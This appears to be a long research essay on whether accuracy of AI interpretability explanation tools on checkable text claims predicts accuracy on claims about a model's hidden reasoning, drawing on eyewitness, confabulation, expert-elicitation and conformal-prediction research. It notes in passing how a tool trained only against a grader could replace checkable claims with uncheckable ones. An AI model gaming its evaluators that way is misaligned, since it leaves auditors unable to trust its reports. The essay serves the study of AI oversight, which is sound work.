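Contradictory answers can't be much more than 50% accurate, since at least one of each pair is wrong. Yet witnesses who contradicted themselves often were nearly as accurate overall as those who rarely did, with correlations generally between 0 and 0.35 across several experiments. Suppose one witness contradicts herself on 2 statements out of 100 and another on 10, and both are right about 95% of everything else. Their overall accuracies are 94% and 90%, a difference of only four points despite five times as many contradictions. This example assumes that witnesses who contradict themselves more are just as accurate in their other statements, which the evidence suggests is mostly true. Fisher and colleagues therefore advise lawyers to challenge only the statements that are inconsistent or otherwise shown to be wrong. CREST, a British centre for security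 research, similarly advises interviewers that only certain types of inconsistency make a memory error more likely.

However, noise could explain some of the missing correlation. Suppose each witness makes ten statements about objects and ten about bystanders, and that witnesses' underlying accuracy varies around 90% with a standard deviation of five points. Chance would then cause most of the variation in their scores. Even if each witness's underlying accuracy were the same on both topics, the measured correlation would be only about 0.22. The experiments therefore give good reason not to extrapolate from a handful of checked statements, but weaker reason to think that witnesses have no general ability to remember accurately. Researchers can avoid this problem with explanation tools, which will produce thousands of claims on request.

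Errors in some statements do seem to predict errors in others when all the statements are of one kind. In one experiment, 77 students studied 60 simple drawings and then listed as many as they could remember, more than once. Students with more items that appeared on one list but not another were less accurate about the items they listed every time, with a correlation of −0.76. The correlation weakened to −0.30 without a few students with extreme scores. In a second experiment, 150 students walked around a table with 40 objects on it, and the correlation was −0.46, or −0.23 without the extreme cases.

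The researchers explain this by differences in how sure people need to be before they report something. Someone with a low threshold reports more false memories and more of the borderline memories that come and go between tests. Such a threshold could link a tool's checkable and uncheckable claims. But every item in these experiments was the name of an object, so the results can't show that a threshold carries over from one kind of claim to another.

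*The Relation between Consistency and Accuracy of Eyewitness Testimony* (Fisher, Brewer and Mitchell, 2009) contrasts two explanations for inconsistent testimony. Lawyers attribute it to a bad witness, while the cognitive explanation is that the cues that prompt a memory change from one interview to the next. If the cognitive explanation is right, some inconsistency is normal even in a good witness.

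### Remembering the details and recognising the face

A witness's most important statement in court is often the identification of the culprit. Jurors can't check it, so a lawyer may test the witness's memory of the surroundings instead. Wells and Leippe (1981) staged a theft and found that this test can mislead. According to the summary of their result in Psychology and Society's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, witnesses who correctly identified the culprit remembered peripheral details less accurately.

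Cutler, Penrod and Martens (1987), in *The Reliability of Eyewitness Identification*, tried to repeat the finding. Their participants watched a video of an armed robbery and later tried to pick the robber out of a videotaped lineup, which included him half the time. They also answered questions about three details: how many people the victim had dealt with before the robbery, the colour of the victim's sweater, and which hand held the weapon. Among 147 participants, those who remembered more details were less likely to be right about the lineup, with a correlation of −0.21.

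The researchers attribute this to participants' willingness to pick someone from the lineup. Participants who remembered more details were also more likely to pick someone, which was often a mistake because half the lineups did not contain the robber. That can't be the whole explanation, because in lineups that did include the robber, choosing was not significantly related to accuracy, yet the researchers report that the other correlations stayed similar.

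Part of the effect probably came from combining two films. Some participants watched a robbery in a liquor store and others watched an outdoor mugging. Those who saw the mugging remembered details better but made far fewer correct identifications (17%, compared with 55% for the robbery). Combining the two groups pushes the correlation below zero even if the two abilities are unrelated among people who saw the same film. The same problem can arise when comparing an explanation tool's two kinds of accuracy. If a tool recovers the words of short prompts well but describes the reasoning behind them badly, and the reverse is true of long prompts, then mixing short and long prompts will produce a negative correlation caused by the difference between the prompts rather than by the tool.

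Another possible explanation is attention, since a witness who studies the sweater has less time for the face. Cutler and colleagues told some participants to judge the personalities of the people they saw and others to judge whether the objects suited the scene. Attending to faces raised correct identifications from 28% to 44%. It should also have lowered the detail score, but it had no significant effect on it.

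A description of the culprit seems more relevant than the colour of a sweater, and in *Neil v. Biggers* (1972) the US Supreme Court included the accuracy of a witness's earlier description among the signs of a reliable identification. In the experiment by Cutler and colleagues, however, errors about the robber's height and weight were unrelated to success with the lineup (correlation −0.04). A later meta-analysis of 33 papers, with 4,278 participants, found a small relationship between describing a face accurately and recognising it. The relationship was stronger in laboratory tests of face recognition than in studies that imitate a real identification.

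This last result bears on whether trust can transfer between an explanation tool's two kinds of claim, those about what a text says and those about what a model was doing with it. Both kinds come from the same activation, roughly as a witness's description and identification of a face come from the same memory. If accuracy carries over only slightly between the witness's two tasks, a shared source is not enough to make it carry over between the tool's two kinds of claim.

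A witness's confidence in a particular claim may be a better guide to its accuracy than the witness's success on other claims, but older studies found only a weak link between confidence and accuracy. Cutler and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20 between confidence and correct identification, and they cite a meta-analysis of 40 experiments with an average of 0.25. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989), in *Eyewitness Accuracy and Confidence*, studied 96 witnesses and found that confidence was only weakly related to accuracy, both across witnesses and across each witness's answers.

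Later researchers revised this view. Wixted and Wells (2017) argue that confidence is usually a highly reliable indicator of accuracy when police use appropriate identification procedures. Wixted, Mickes and Fisher, in *Rethinking the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory*, extend the argument to eyewitness memory more broadly, provided the memory is uncontaminated and is being tested for the first time. An experiment with 144 pairs of students compared witnesses' confidence with their interviewers'. One student in each pair watched a person on video, and the other interviewed them and administered a photo lineup. The interviewers could tell accurate witnesses from inaccurate ones to some extent, but the witnesses' own ratings predicted accuracy better, and adding the interviewers' ratings didn't improve the prediction. An activation oracle that answers fluently without expressing uncertainty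 gives its reader no comparable signal of accuracy.

### Reasons people give for what they did

A witness to a robbery describes events, but an auditor wants to know why a model did something. The nearest human equivalent is a person explaining their own behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people are often bad at such explanations, even when they describe everything else well.

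In their best-known example, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, so position apparently had a large influence. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson also described situations like those in their experiments to outside observers and asked what would influence a person's judgement. The observers' guesses closely resembled the reasons participants gave for their own behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that participants had applied the same common theories of behaviour as the observers instead of looking inward, and that their reports were right when those theories happened to be right. An explanation tool that relied on text inversion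 would guess at a model's reasoning in the same way.

Smith and Miller (1978) pointed out that the experimenters knew what had influenced people because they had compared groups, while each participant had been in only one group. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson's account is hard to refute, since Nisbett and Wilson can explain any accurate report by saying that the participant's theory happened to be right. Newell and Shanks (2014) questioned the interpretation of the stocking experiment. Suppose a shopper inspects the pairs from left to right and each pair seems slightly better than the last. "This one seemed better made" is then a true report of the immediate reason, and position influenced the choice indirectly, by producing that impression. Ericsson and Simon (1980) took a middle position, arguing that people report accurately on what they are attending to while they think aloud,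 but unreliably when they reconstruct their reasons later.

The objection about stockings raises the question for auditors of which cause an explanation should name. A tool might correctly report that a model judged an answer wrong but miss that a misleading mark in the prompt caused the judgement. Whether that is an error depends on what the auditor asked.

The choice blindness experiments avoid the problem of distant causes by making the stated reason impossible. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph, and they explained their choice. On 3 of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. People noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% when suspicions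 voiced later are included.

Many of the others explained why they had preferred a face they had actually rejected. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, though the woman he had originally chosen wore none. Anyone could check that the woman in the photograph wore earrings, but they could not have been the reason for his choice. Such explanations would score well if they were graded on whether they matched the photograph.

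People who invent reasons for a switched choice may not do so for ordinary choices, because the switch may have made them reconstruct a reason they would otherwise have remembered. Johansson and colleagues compared explanations of switched and unswitched choices and found them much alike in how specific, emotional and certain they were. This similarity suggests that people may invent reasons for ordinary choices too, but true and invented reasons could easily score the same on those scales.

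Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the procedure with an added step. For some choices, an interviewer helped participants carefully describe how they had chosen, before they learned of any switch. Participants noticed 80% of the switches with this help and about a third without it. People may therefore have better access to their choices than they normally use, and the questioning determines how much they report. Similarly, an activation might encode the answer to a question even though the tool's usual explanation leaves it out.

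### Why liars avoid details that can be checked

All the errors so far were honest, but when a witness lies deliberately, the mix of checkable and uncheckable statements can itself be informative. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014) start from the dilemma that liars want to include details, because a detailed account sounds true, but every detail gives an investigator something to check. A liar will therefore tend to mention having walked past some strangers rather than having paid by card at a named café. In the verifiability approach, investigators count the details they could check, such as activities with identifiable people or in front of cameras, and treat a shortage of them as a sign of lying.

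Verschuere, Bogaard and Meijer (2021) combined the experiments in a meta-analysis. Truth tellers gave more checkable details than liars, by a bit less than half a standard deviation. With a difference of that size, an investigator who read one true and one false statement and picked the one with more checkable details as true would be right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method tends to work better when interviewers tell people in advance that their statements will be checked, because this prompts truth tellers to volunteer evidence that liars don't have.

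The approach relies on a liar knowing which details an investigator can check, wanting to be believed, and fearing being caught. An explanation tool has no such knowledge, desire or fear. An NLA's reward does not depend on whether a reader later compares a claim with the text, so an explanation full of statements about the model's motives is not suspicious in the way that an alibi without names or places would be. Training could still produce a similar pattern without any motive. If a developer penalized only claims that a grader could show to be false, the tool could score better by replacing checkable claims with uncheckable ones.

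Witnesses also differ from explanation tools in that a witness has one memory of the event, and retelling it can change it. A second interview thus partly measures how well the witness remembers the first. An auditor can run a tool twice on the same activation, and the second explanation will not depend on the first. Claims that recur across separate runs are therefore better evidence of what the tool draws from the activation than a witness's repeated claims are of what the witness saw. The auditor still can't tell from repetition whether a claim is a true description or a guess that the tool makes every time.

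### What listeners make of it

A valid rule for transferring trust is of little use if readers ignore it, and jurors often respond to features of testimony that have no bearing on its accuracy. Bell and Loftus (1989) gave mock jurors a case about a robbery and murder at a shop. In one version, a witness recalled that a customer had asked for a few items, and in another the witness named them as Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi. Such details made jurors more inclined to accept the witness's side, though the brand names had nothing to do with who committed the crime. In a separate experiment with two opposing eyewitnesses, mock jurors thought better of a witness who gave details when the other gave none.

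The effect is not reliable. Psychology and Society notes that Bell and Jones (1994) found no statistically significant effect of minor details on judgements of honesty in four studies. But if the effect does apply to explanation tools, a small, vivid detail like the white jacket that Anthropic's NLA invented for the carrot couplet could make the rest of the explanation more believable to a reader who doesn't compare it with the text.

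People respond more sensibly once they learn that a witness has made a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) compared witnesses who had been confident about a statement that proved false with witnesses who had been unsure about it. The error damaged the confident witnesses' credibility more. In the second experiment, according to the British Psychological Society (BPS), two witnesses testified about a car accident, and people at first believed the more confident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, people found the unconfident one more credible.

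In two further experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had people choose between opposing witnesses to a car accident. People preferred the better-calibrated witness, the one whose confidence had matched the facts, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their choices. Trust transferred between topics, since an error about the morning changed how far people believed an account of the accident. Judging witnesses this way is more defensible than following the legal maxim because it takes into account how sure the witness claimed to be. A confident mistake suggests that the witness can't tell good memories from bad ones, which may well affect other answers. A reader can apply this to an explanation tool only if the tool is more confident about some claims than others and the reader can find its errors.

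People who read language models' explanations often lack both. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 participants questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They picked the questions to cover a range of model confidence, so the three models, all now several generations old, were right only 50% to 63% of the time. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

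Steyvers and colleagues then changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the probability the model assigned to its answer, so that a low-probability answer began with an expression of doubt. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' probabilities contained usable information about their reliability that their normal prose did not convey.

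Giving people something to check against does not by itself calibrate their trust. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people used retrieved passages, a model's explanations, or both to judge whether claims were true. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was above 0.6 both when they were right and when they were wrong. People who saw only explanations were less confident than people who saw retrieved passages, whether their judgements were correct or not, so the explanations seem to have made them more cautious without helping them tell which of their judgements were correct.

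Auditors increasingly have language models read explanations for them, and these readers may be no more discerning than people. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judge forecasts of a household's electricity use, with and without a written explanation. In one task, which was to estimate the size of the forecast's error, the judges were right 42% of the time with the numerical data alone and 39% with the explanation added. Across five tasks, explanations never improved accuracy. The researchers also report that explanations raised the judges' confidence, and that filler text had the same effect, though in the error task the explanation added almost nothing to the confidence the judges already had from the data. Most worryingly, when forecasts were based on abnormal inputs, explanations made the judges less likely to flag an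 unreliable prediction.

Another experiment gave people a model's answers with no way to verify them, which is almost exactly the position of someone reading about a model's private reasoning. Reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People got better at telling right answers from wrong ones only when they saw an argument for the answer beside an argument against it.

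## Scoring on known answers: expert panels and machine classifiers

Engineers can test the experts they consult by asking questions with known answers, and researchers can do the same with classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. A court usually can't test a witness this way. Engineers and researchers use the scores to decide how far to rely on a source for other questions. Both groups have found that the scores predict accuracy fairly well on further questions of the same kind, but much less reliably when the kind of question changes.

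### Cooke's classical model

In 1988, the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed the best-known method for scoring experts, called the classical model. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets. Experts answer target questions, which the analyst wants answered, and seed questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions or will soon learn them, but the experts do not know them.

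Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a study of the damage done by species that ships carried into the US Great Lakes. Before the official figures for 2006 came out, nine experts answered 13 seed questions about that year, such as how many pounds of fish commercial boats had landed. They also answered 41 target questions, some about what those figures would have been if the St. Lawrence Seaway had never opened to ocean-going ships. Nobody will ever observe those hypothetical figures, so these answers are as uncheckable as a claim about a model's internal reasoning.

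For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four intervals, and the true value should fall into them with probabilities $p=(0.05,\,0.45,\,0.45,\,0.05)$. If a fraction $s_i$ of the $N$ true values actually falls into interval $i$, the mismatch is

$$2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}.$$

Cooke's *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* explains that this quantity approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom if the expert's percentiles are right. The calibration score, which Cooke also calls statistical accuracy, is the probability that an expert with correct percentiles would show at least this much mismatch by chance. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

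An expert could score well by giving very wide ranges, so the model also measures information, meaning how concentrated the expert's answers are:

$$\text{Inf}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\int f_j(x)\,\ln\frac{f_j(x)}{g_j(x)}\,dx.$$

Here $f_j$ is the distribution built from the expert's percentiles for question $j$, and $g_j$ is a background distribution, often one that spreads probability evenly over a range covering every expert's answers. Doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range. The score doesn't depend on the true values, so an expert can always raise it by giving narrower ranges.

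An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off. Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions, with information scores invented for the example and a cut-off of 0.05:

| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 46% |
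| Ben | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.5 | 0.59 | 54% |
| Cara | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.8 | 0.003 | 0 |

Six of the ten true values fell outside Cara's ranges, which should have contained nine of them. Her narrow ranges can't make up for this, and even without the cut-off she would get only 0.3% of the weight. Calibration scores on a real panel often differ by factors of thousands or more, while information scores typically differ by a factor of about three, so calibration mostly determines the experts' weights. In practice, Cooke chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast its best score on the seeds, rather than fixing it at 0.05.

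Ben's lower calibration score means less than it seems to. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes two imaginary experts who have the same counts as Ann and Ben, and whose 90% ranges are identical to each other. The lower-scoring expert differs only in four medians, each exactly equal to the true value. A true value equal to the median counts as falling in the interval below it, so these perfect guesses unbalance the counts. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above roughly 0.05 as good and ignoring finer differences.

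Cooke reports that only 140 of 530 experts in studies since 2006 reached a score of 0.05. In the Great Lakes study, all nine experts had strong credentials, but their scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. Colson and Cooke also review evidence that experts' rankings of one another correlate with experience and publications but not with performance, which is a reason for novices to judge experts by their track records rather than their reputations.

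### Does the score hold up on other questions?

Averaging the nine Great Lakes experts' forecasts equally gave a combined forecast with a calibration score of 0.04. Weighting the experts by performance raised the score to 0.93 by putting all the weight on two of them. But the analysts had chosen those weights using the same 13 questions they used to score the combined forecast, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

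Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the method performs on questions not used to set the weights. Analysts rarely learn the answers to target questions, so he removed one seed question at a time, recomputed the weights from the rest and tested the new combination on the removed question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily happen by chance.

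Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, objected that Clemen's procedure is biased. Removing a question raises the weight of experts who got it wrong and lowers the weight of those who got it right, so the new weights make the combined answer to that question worse. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) illustrates this with two forecasters of coin tosses. One puts the chance of heads at 80% and the other at 20%, and ten tosses come up five heads and five tails. Weighting the forecasters by how well they fit the tosses gives them equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If an analyst removes one tail, the first forecaster fits the remaining nine tosses four times as well as the second, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail a chance of only 32%. The same happens with every toss, so the procedure makes the weighting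 look much worse than it is.

Cooke preferred to set the weights on one half of the seeds and test them on the other. Later researchers tried many splits, most thoroughly Eggstaff and colleagues, who in 2014 used every possible division of the seeds (1,022 for ten questions). Colson and Cooke argued for setting the weights on 80% of the seeds, because weights based on only a few questions vary too much. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended that analysis from 33 studies to 49 in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020).

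| Researchers | Seeds held back for testing | Performance weights beat equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | One at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke | Half | 20 of 26 tests, from 13 studies |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible split | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke | About 20% | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | About 20% | 42 of 49 studies |

If the two methods were equally good, 42 or more wins in 49 would happen about twice in ten million tries. In the 33 studies, performance weights scored 3.4 times as high as equal weights on the questions used to set them, but only 1.4 times as high on held-back questions. In the 49 studies, performance weights were somewhat worse calibrated than equal weights, at 0.43 against 0.54, and won because their ranges were narrower.

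An average advantage is also weak evidence about any one panel. In a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, performance weights did better than equal weights on the seeds used to set them but worse on held-back seeds, however the researchers split the questions. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds, eight experts received weight on at least one split. For seven of them, the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which questions the analyst held back. Cooke and colleagues conclude that these tests support the method of weighting but not any particular set of weights.

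Another test checks whether some experts really are better than others or were just lucky. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) randomly shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who each gave a mixture of real people's answers. If the differences between experts were only noise, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score exceeded 95% of the shuffled averages. Luck would produce only two or three such studies. An expert's skill at judging uncertainty therefore persists from one seed question to the next.

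All of this evidence concerns how well performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others. It does not test whether performance on seed questions predicts performance on target questions, which corresponds to transfer of trust. An auditor would have the same kind of evidence after splitting each explanation tool's claims about text in half and finding that the tools that scored best on one half also scored best on the other. This would show that accuracy about text is a stable property of a tool.

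Agreement among experts can't replace scoring them on known answers. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 40 large panels from a database of 107. The experts who most often agreed with the others about which values to rule out tended to be the better ones on panels whose members were mostly well calibrated, but the worse ones on poorly calibrated panels. Readers would therefore need to know whether a panel was reliable before they could learn anything from its agreement. The same is probably true of a group of explanation tools that all report the same hidden motive.

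### What makes a seed question representative

The method doesn't test whether performance on the seeds carries over to the targets, so it depends on choosing seeds that call for the same skill. General-knowledge questions work badly as seeds. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better than other people on questions like the population of Venice, and that their answers to such questions don't predict how well they judge matters in their own field.

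Hanea and Nane sort seeds by whether they come from the target's subject or a neighbouring one, and by whether they ask for a prediction or a past fact. They consider predictions in the same subject the most desirable, and past facts from a neighbouring subject a last resort. If the target question is how many European children will be unvaccinated in 2030, a good seed would ask for the numbers from the past few years, shortly before the official report comes out. For some targets, the analyst has to use less desirable seeds. One panel had to judge how a parasite affects an oyster species in which nobody had studied it. Its seeds asked about the same parasite in another oyster, and about another parasite in the same oyster.

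The format of seed questions matters as well as their subject. Hanea and Nane want seeds to ask for exactly the same kind of answer as the targets, because they see no reason to expect skill at one task to carry over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between quantities. These results, like the negative correlation between remembering details and recognising faces, are a reason not to assume that two tasks on the same material use the same ability.

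Seeds should also require experts to reason about uncertainty, not just remember facts. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seeds. From practical experience, Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 if there are no more than 35 target questions and the experts have at least a day. They also warn that the chi-squared approximation is poor with only ten seeds, which is another reason not to read much into small differences between calibration scores.

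By these standards, statements about the input text are weak seeds for statements about a model's reasoning, because they concern the same activation but involve a different task. Finding the name of a dynasty in an activation is close to a test of recall, whereas explaining why the model is about to write something requires describing what the information does. A better seed would be a question about the model's internal state that has the same form as the claim the auditor cares about and that researchers can settle by experiment. The experiment with misleading marks on multiple-choice answers used this kind of question, because removing the mark showed whether it had caused the mistake.

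### Answering only when confidence is high

Cooke's method scores the source, while machine-learning researchers more often score each answer, using a number that reflects the system's confidence. For an activation oracle, this could be the probability it gives to "yes". An NLA does not output a confidence score, but an auditor could run it ten times on the same activation and count how many explanations include the claim.

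In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold $t$ and otherwise abstains. Two quantities describe the result:

$$\text{coverage}(t)=P(\text{confidence}\ge t),\qquad \text{risk}(t)=P(\text{wrong}\mid \text{confidence}\ge t).$$

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 claims, of which 300 are false:

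| Confidence | Claims | False | Average confidence | Actual accuracy | Coverage if the tool stops here | Risk if the tool stops here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 200 | 10 | 97% | 95% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 200 | 30 | 90% | 85% | 40% | 10% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 300 | 90 | 80% | 70% | 70% | 19% |
| Below 0.70 | 300 | 170 | 60% | 43% | 100% | 30% |

The last two columns form a risk-coverage curve. A reader who can tolerate one false claim in ten would keep the top two groups and discard 60% of the tool's claims, including 340 true ones. The risk would stay near 30% at every threshold if confidence were unrelated to accuracy, so abstaining would not reduce it. If every true claim had higher confidence than every false one, the tool could make 700 claims without an error.

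The curve depends only on the order in which confidence ranks the claims, so it doesn't reveal whether "80%" means 80%. The tool in the table is overconfident in every group. Expected calibration error measures this as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

The gaps are 2, 5, 10 and 17 percentage points, and their weighted average is about 9. A developer with enough checked claims can correct the gaps by relabelling, for instance by reporting 70% wherever the tool now reports 80%. That lowers the calibration error without making the tool better at separating true claims from false ones.

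Cooke uses an example to show that a forecaster can have one of the two qualities without the other. Two forecasters each predict rain for 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 15% of the days when she puts the chance of rain at 15%, and the same holds for every other number she gives. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. He is badly calibrated, since 55% should not mean certain rain, but once someone has worked out how to read his forecasts, they are far more useful than hers for deciding whether to take an umbrella.

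Calibration can also look perfect overall and fail for each kind of claim. For example, a tool might give every claim a confidence of 70%. If 60% of its claims are about the text and 90% of those are right, while 40% are about reasoning and 40% of those are right, then it is right 70% of the time overall and its calibration error is zero. A reader who relied on the stated confidence would still be far too suspicious of its claims about the text and far too trusting of its claims about reasoning. An ordinary audit would not reveal this, because it checks only the claims about the text.

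### When the questions change

A threshold set on one kind of question may not give the same error rate on another. Kamath, Jia and Liang studied this in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), using language models much weaker than today's. They trained a system to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on a mixture of these and questions from other sources. The system was overconfident on unfamiliar material, so its own probabilities were a poor guide to when it was wrong. They therefore trained a second model to predict the first one's errors, using Wikipedia questions and questions from one other source, and tested it on sources neither model had seen. When they required 80% accuracy, the system could answer 56% of the questions with this predictor, compared with 48% using its own probabilities, so labelled examples from one unfamiliar source helped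 with others.

In 2022, Garg and colleagues proposed a way to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new questions without labelling any of them. If the classifier gets 80% of the old, labelled questions right, the developer finds the level that its confidence exceeds on 80% of those questions. If its confidence exceeds the same level on 65% of the new questions, its estimated accuracy on them is 65%. In their experiments, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

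They also proved that no such method can work in general without assumptions about how the data have changed. If a procedure could find the accuracy of any classifier on unlabelled data, a developer could give it two classifiers that disagree about only one group of items, and the more accurate one would have the right label for most of that group. Repeating this would reveal the best labels for every group, although the data contained none. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as knowing the answers. This is Manski's problem of missing outcomes again, and a tool's confidence in its claims about reasoning does not solve it, because that confidence may not change in step with the true accuracy.

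Many real changes are much less damaging than the worst case. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues compared a large number of image classifiers on the data they were built for and on new data, such as photographs collected later or satellite images from other years. Accuracy usually dropped on the new data. But when they plotted new accuracy against old, with both axes rescaled in a standard way, the classifiers lay close to a straight line, so a classifier's accuracy on the old images predicted its accuracy on the new ones. The relationship was much weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for tissue slides from a hospital that had not supplied the training data. Teney and colleagues later found real datasets, including those tissue slides, on which classifiers that did better on the old data sometimes did worse on the new.

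This kind of evidence bears most directly on explanation tools, because it relates two measured accuracies across many systems. It has two limits for an auditor. First, fitting the line between the two accuracies requires labels for the new data for at least some systems, which Miller and colleagues had. Second, in nearly all their comparisons the pictures changed but the task stayed the same, such as recognising dogs in new photographs instead of old ones. An explanation tool has to find out something different when it moves from the text to the model's reasoning.

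Work on language models suggests that this difference matters. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that a model trained to predict whether it would answer correctly could partly do this on new tasks, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on them. *No Answer Needed* (2025) studied models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers recorded each model's activations after it had read a question but before it began to answer, and trained a linear predictor on them to predict whether the answer would be right. A predictor trained on trivia also worked on other sets of factual questions, where it outperformed the models' stated confidence, but it did poorly on questions that required mathematical reasoning.

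The signal therefore carried over between sets of facts, but not from recalling facts to working out an answer. For explanation tools, text claims about Korean history and text claims about poetry are like two sets of trivia, while a claim that the model is planning a rhyme may be more like the mathematics. This comparison is only suggestive, because the predictor judged a model's answers to questions, not its descriptions of another model.

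### Dropping claims and making them vaguer

Conformal methods use a set of checked answers to choose a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto's version for language models splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score and drops those below the threshold. An auditor could apply this to an explanation tool.

1. Take 99 explanations and check every claim in them.
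2. For each explanation, find the lowest cut-off at which all the remaining claims are true.
3. Sort the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and pick the 90th.
4. Apply that cut-off to new explanations.

If a new explanation comes from the same source as the 99, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ordering. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that it is no higher than the 90th, in which case every claim that survives is true. This holds even if the confidence scores are bad, but the cut-off is then very high and few claims survive.

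Dropping claims doesn't help when an answer consists of a single claim. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025), Jiang, Liu and Van Durme make the claim vaguer instead. Asked for the largest city in the United States, a model might answer "Los Angeles" most often and "New York" or "Chicago" at other times. Their system samples many answers, groups those that mean the same, and starts with the most common group. It then adds other groups step by step, closest in meaning first, and at each step a language model writes a statement that covers the groups so far. "Los Angeles" might become "a coastal city", which is also true of New York.

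The system chooses how specific its answers should be by testing each level of specificity on questions with known answers. It keeps a level only if the tests give enough evidence that its error rate is acceptable. Jiang and colleagues test each level separately because the language model that writes the statements doesn't always make each one broader than the last. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model gave factually correct answers to a difficult set of questions more often than GPT-4o did, by giving less specific answers.

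However, a claim can become too vague to be useful to an auditor. "The model suspects that this is a test" might become "the model is considering its situation", which is more likely to be true but gives the auditor no reason to act. Judging whether a vaguer claim is still useful is a separate task from controlling its error rate.

The guarantee is also an average over all the explanations the auditor will see. Suppose 95% of explanations are routine and wrong 5% of the time, while the other 5% describe hidden motives and are always wrong. The overall error rate is 9.75%, which satisfies a 90% guarantee even though every explanation about hidden motives is wrong. This could happen even if the auditor had checked some of those explanations.

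The problem is worse if the auditor has checked only claims about the text. The argument about the 100 places works because the new explanation comes from the same collection as the 99 old ones. A claim about reasoning doesn't come from a collection of claims about text, so the auditor can't say how likely it is to land in any given place. The method would still produce a cut-off and apply it to claims about reasoning, but the 90% figure would not apply to them.

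### Reweighting the checked claims

When the new claims differ from the checked ones in known ways, an auditor can give more weight to the checked claims that resemble the new ones. Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to do this for conformal methods. Each checked claim with features $x$ gets the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{checked}}(x)},$$

and the auditor chooses the cut-off from the weighted list. Suppose 80 of 100 checked claims are specific and 70% of those are true, while the other 20 are vague and 90% of those are true. Overall accuracy is 74%. If only 30% of the new claims are specific, each checked specific claim gets a weight of 0.3/0.8, or about 0.4, and each vague one 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. The estimate for the new claims rises to 84%.

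The adjustment makes the estimate less precise because the 20 vague claims now get most of the weight. The usual formula for the effective number of observations, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives 39 instead of 100. If only two of the checked claims had been vague, the effective number would have been about four.

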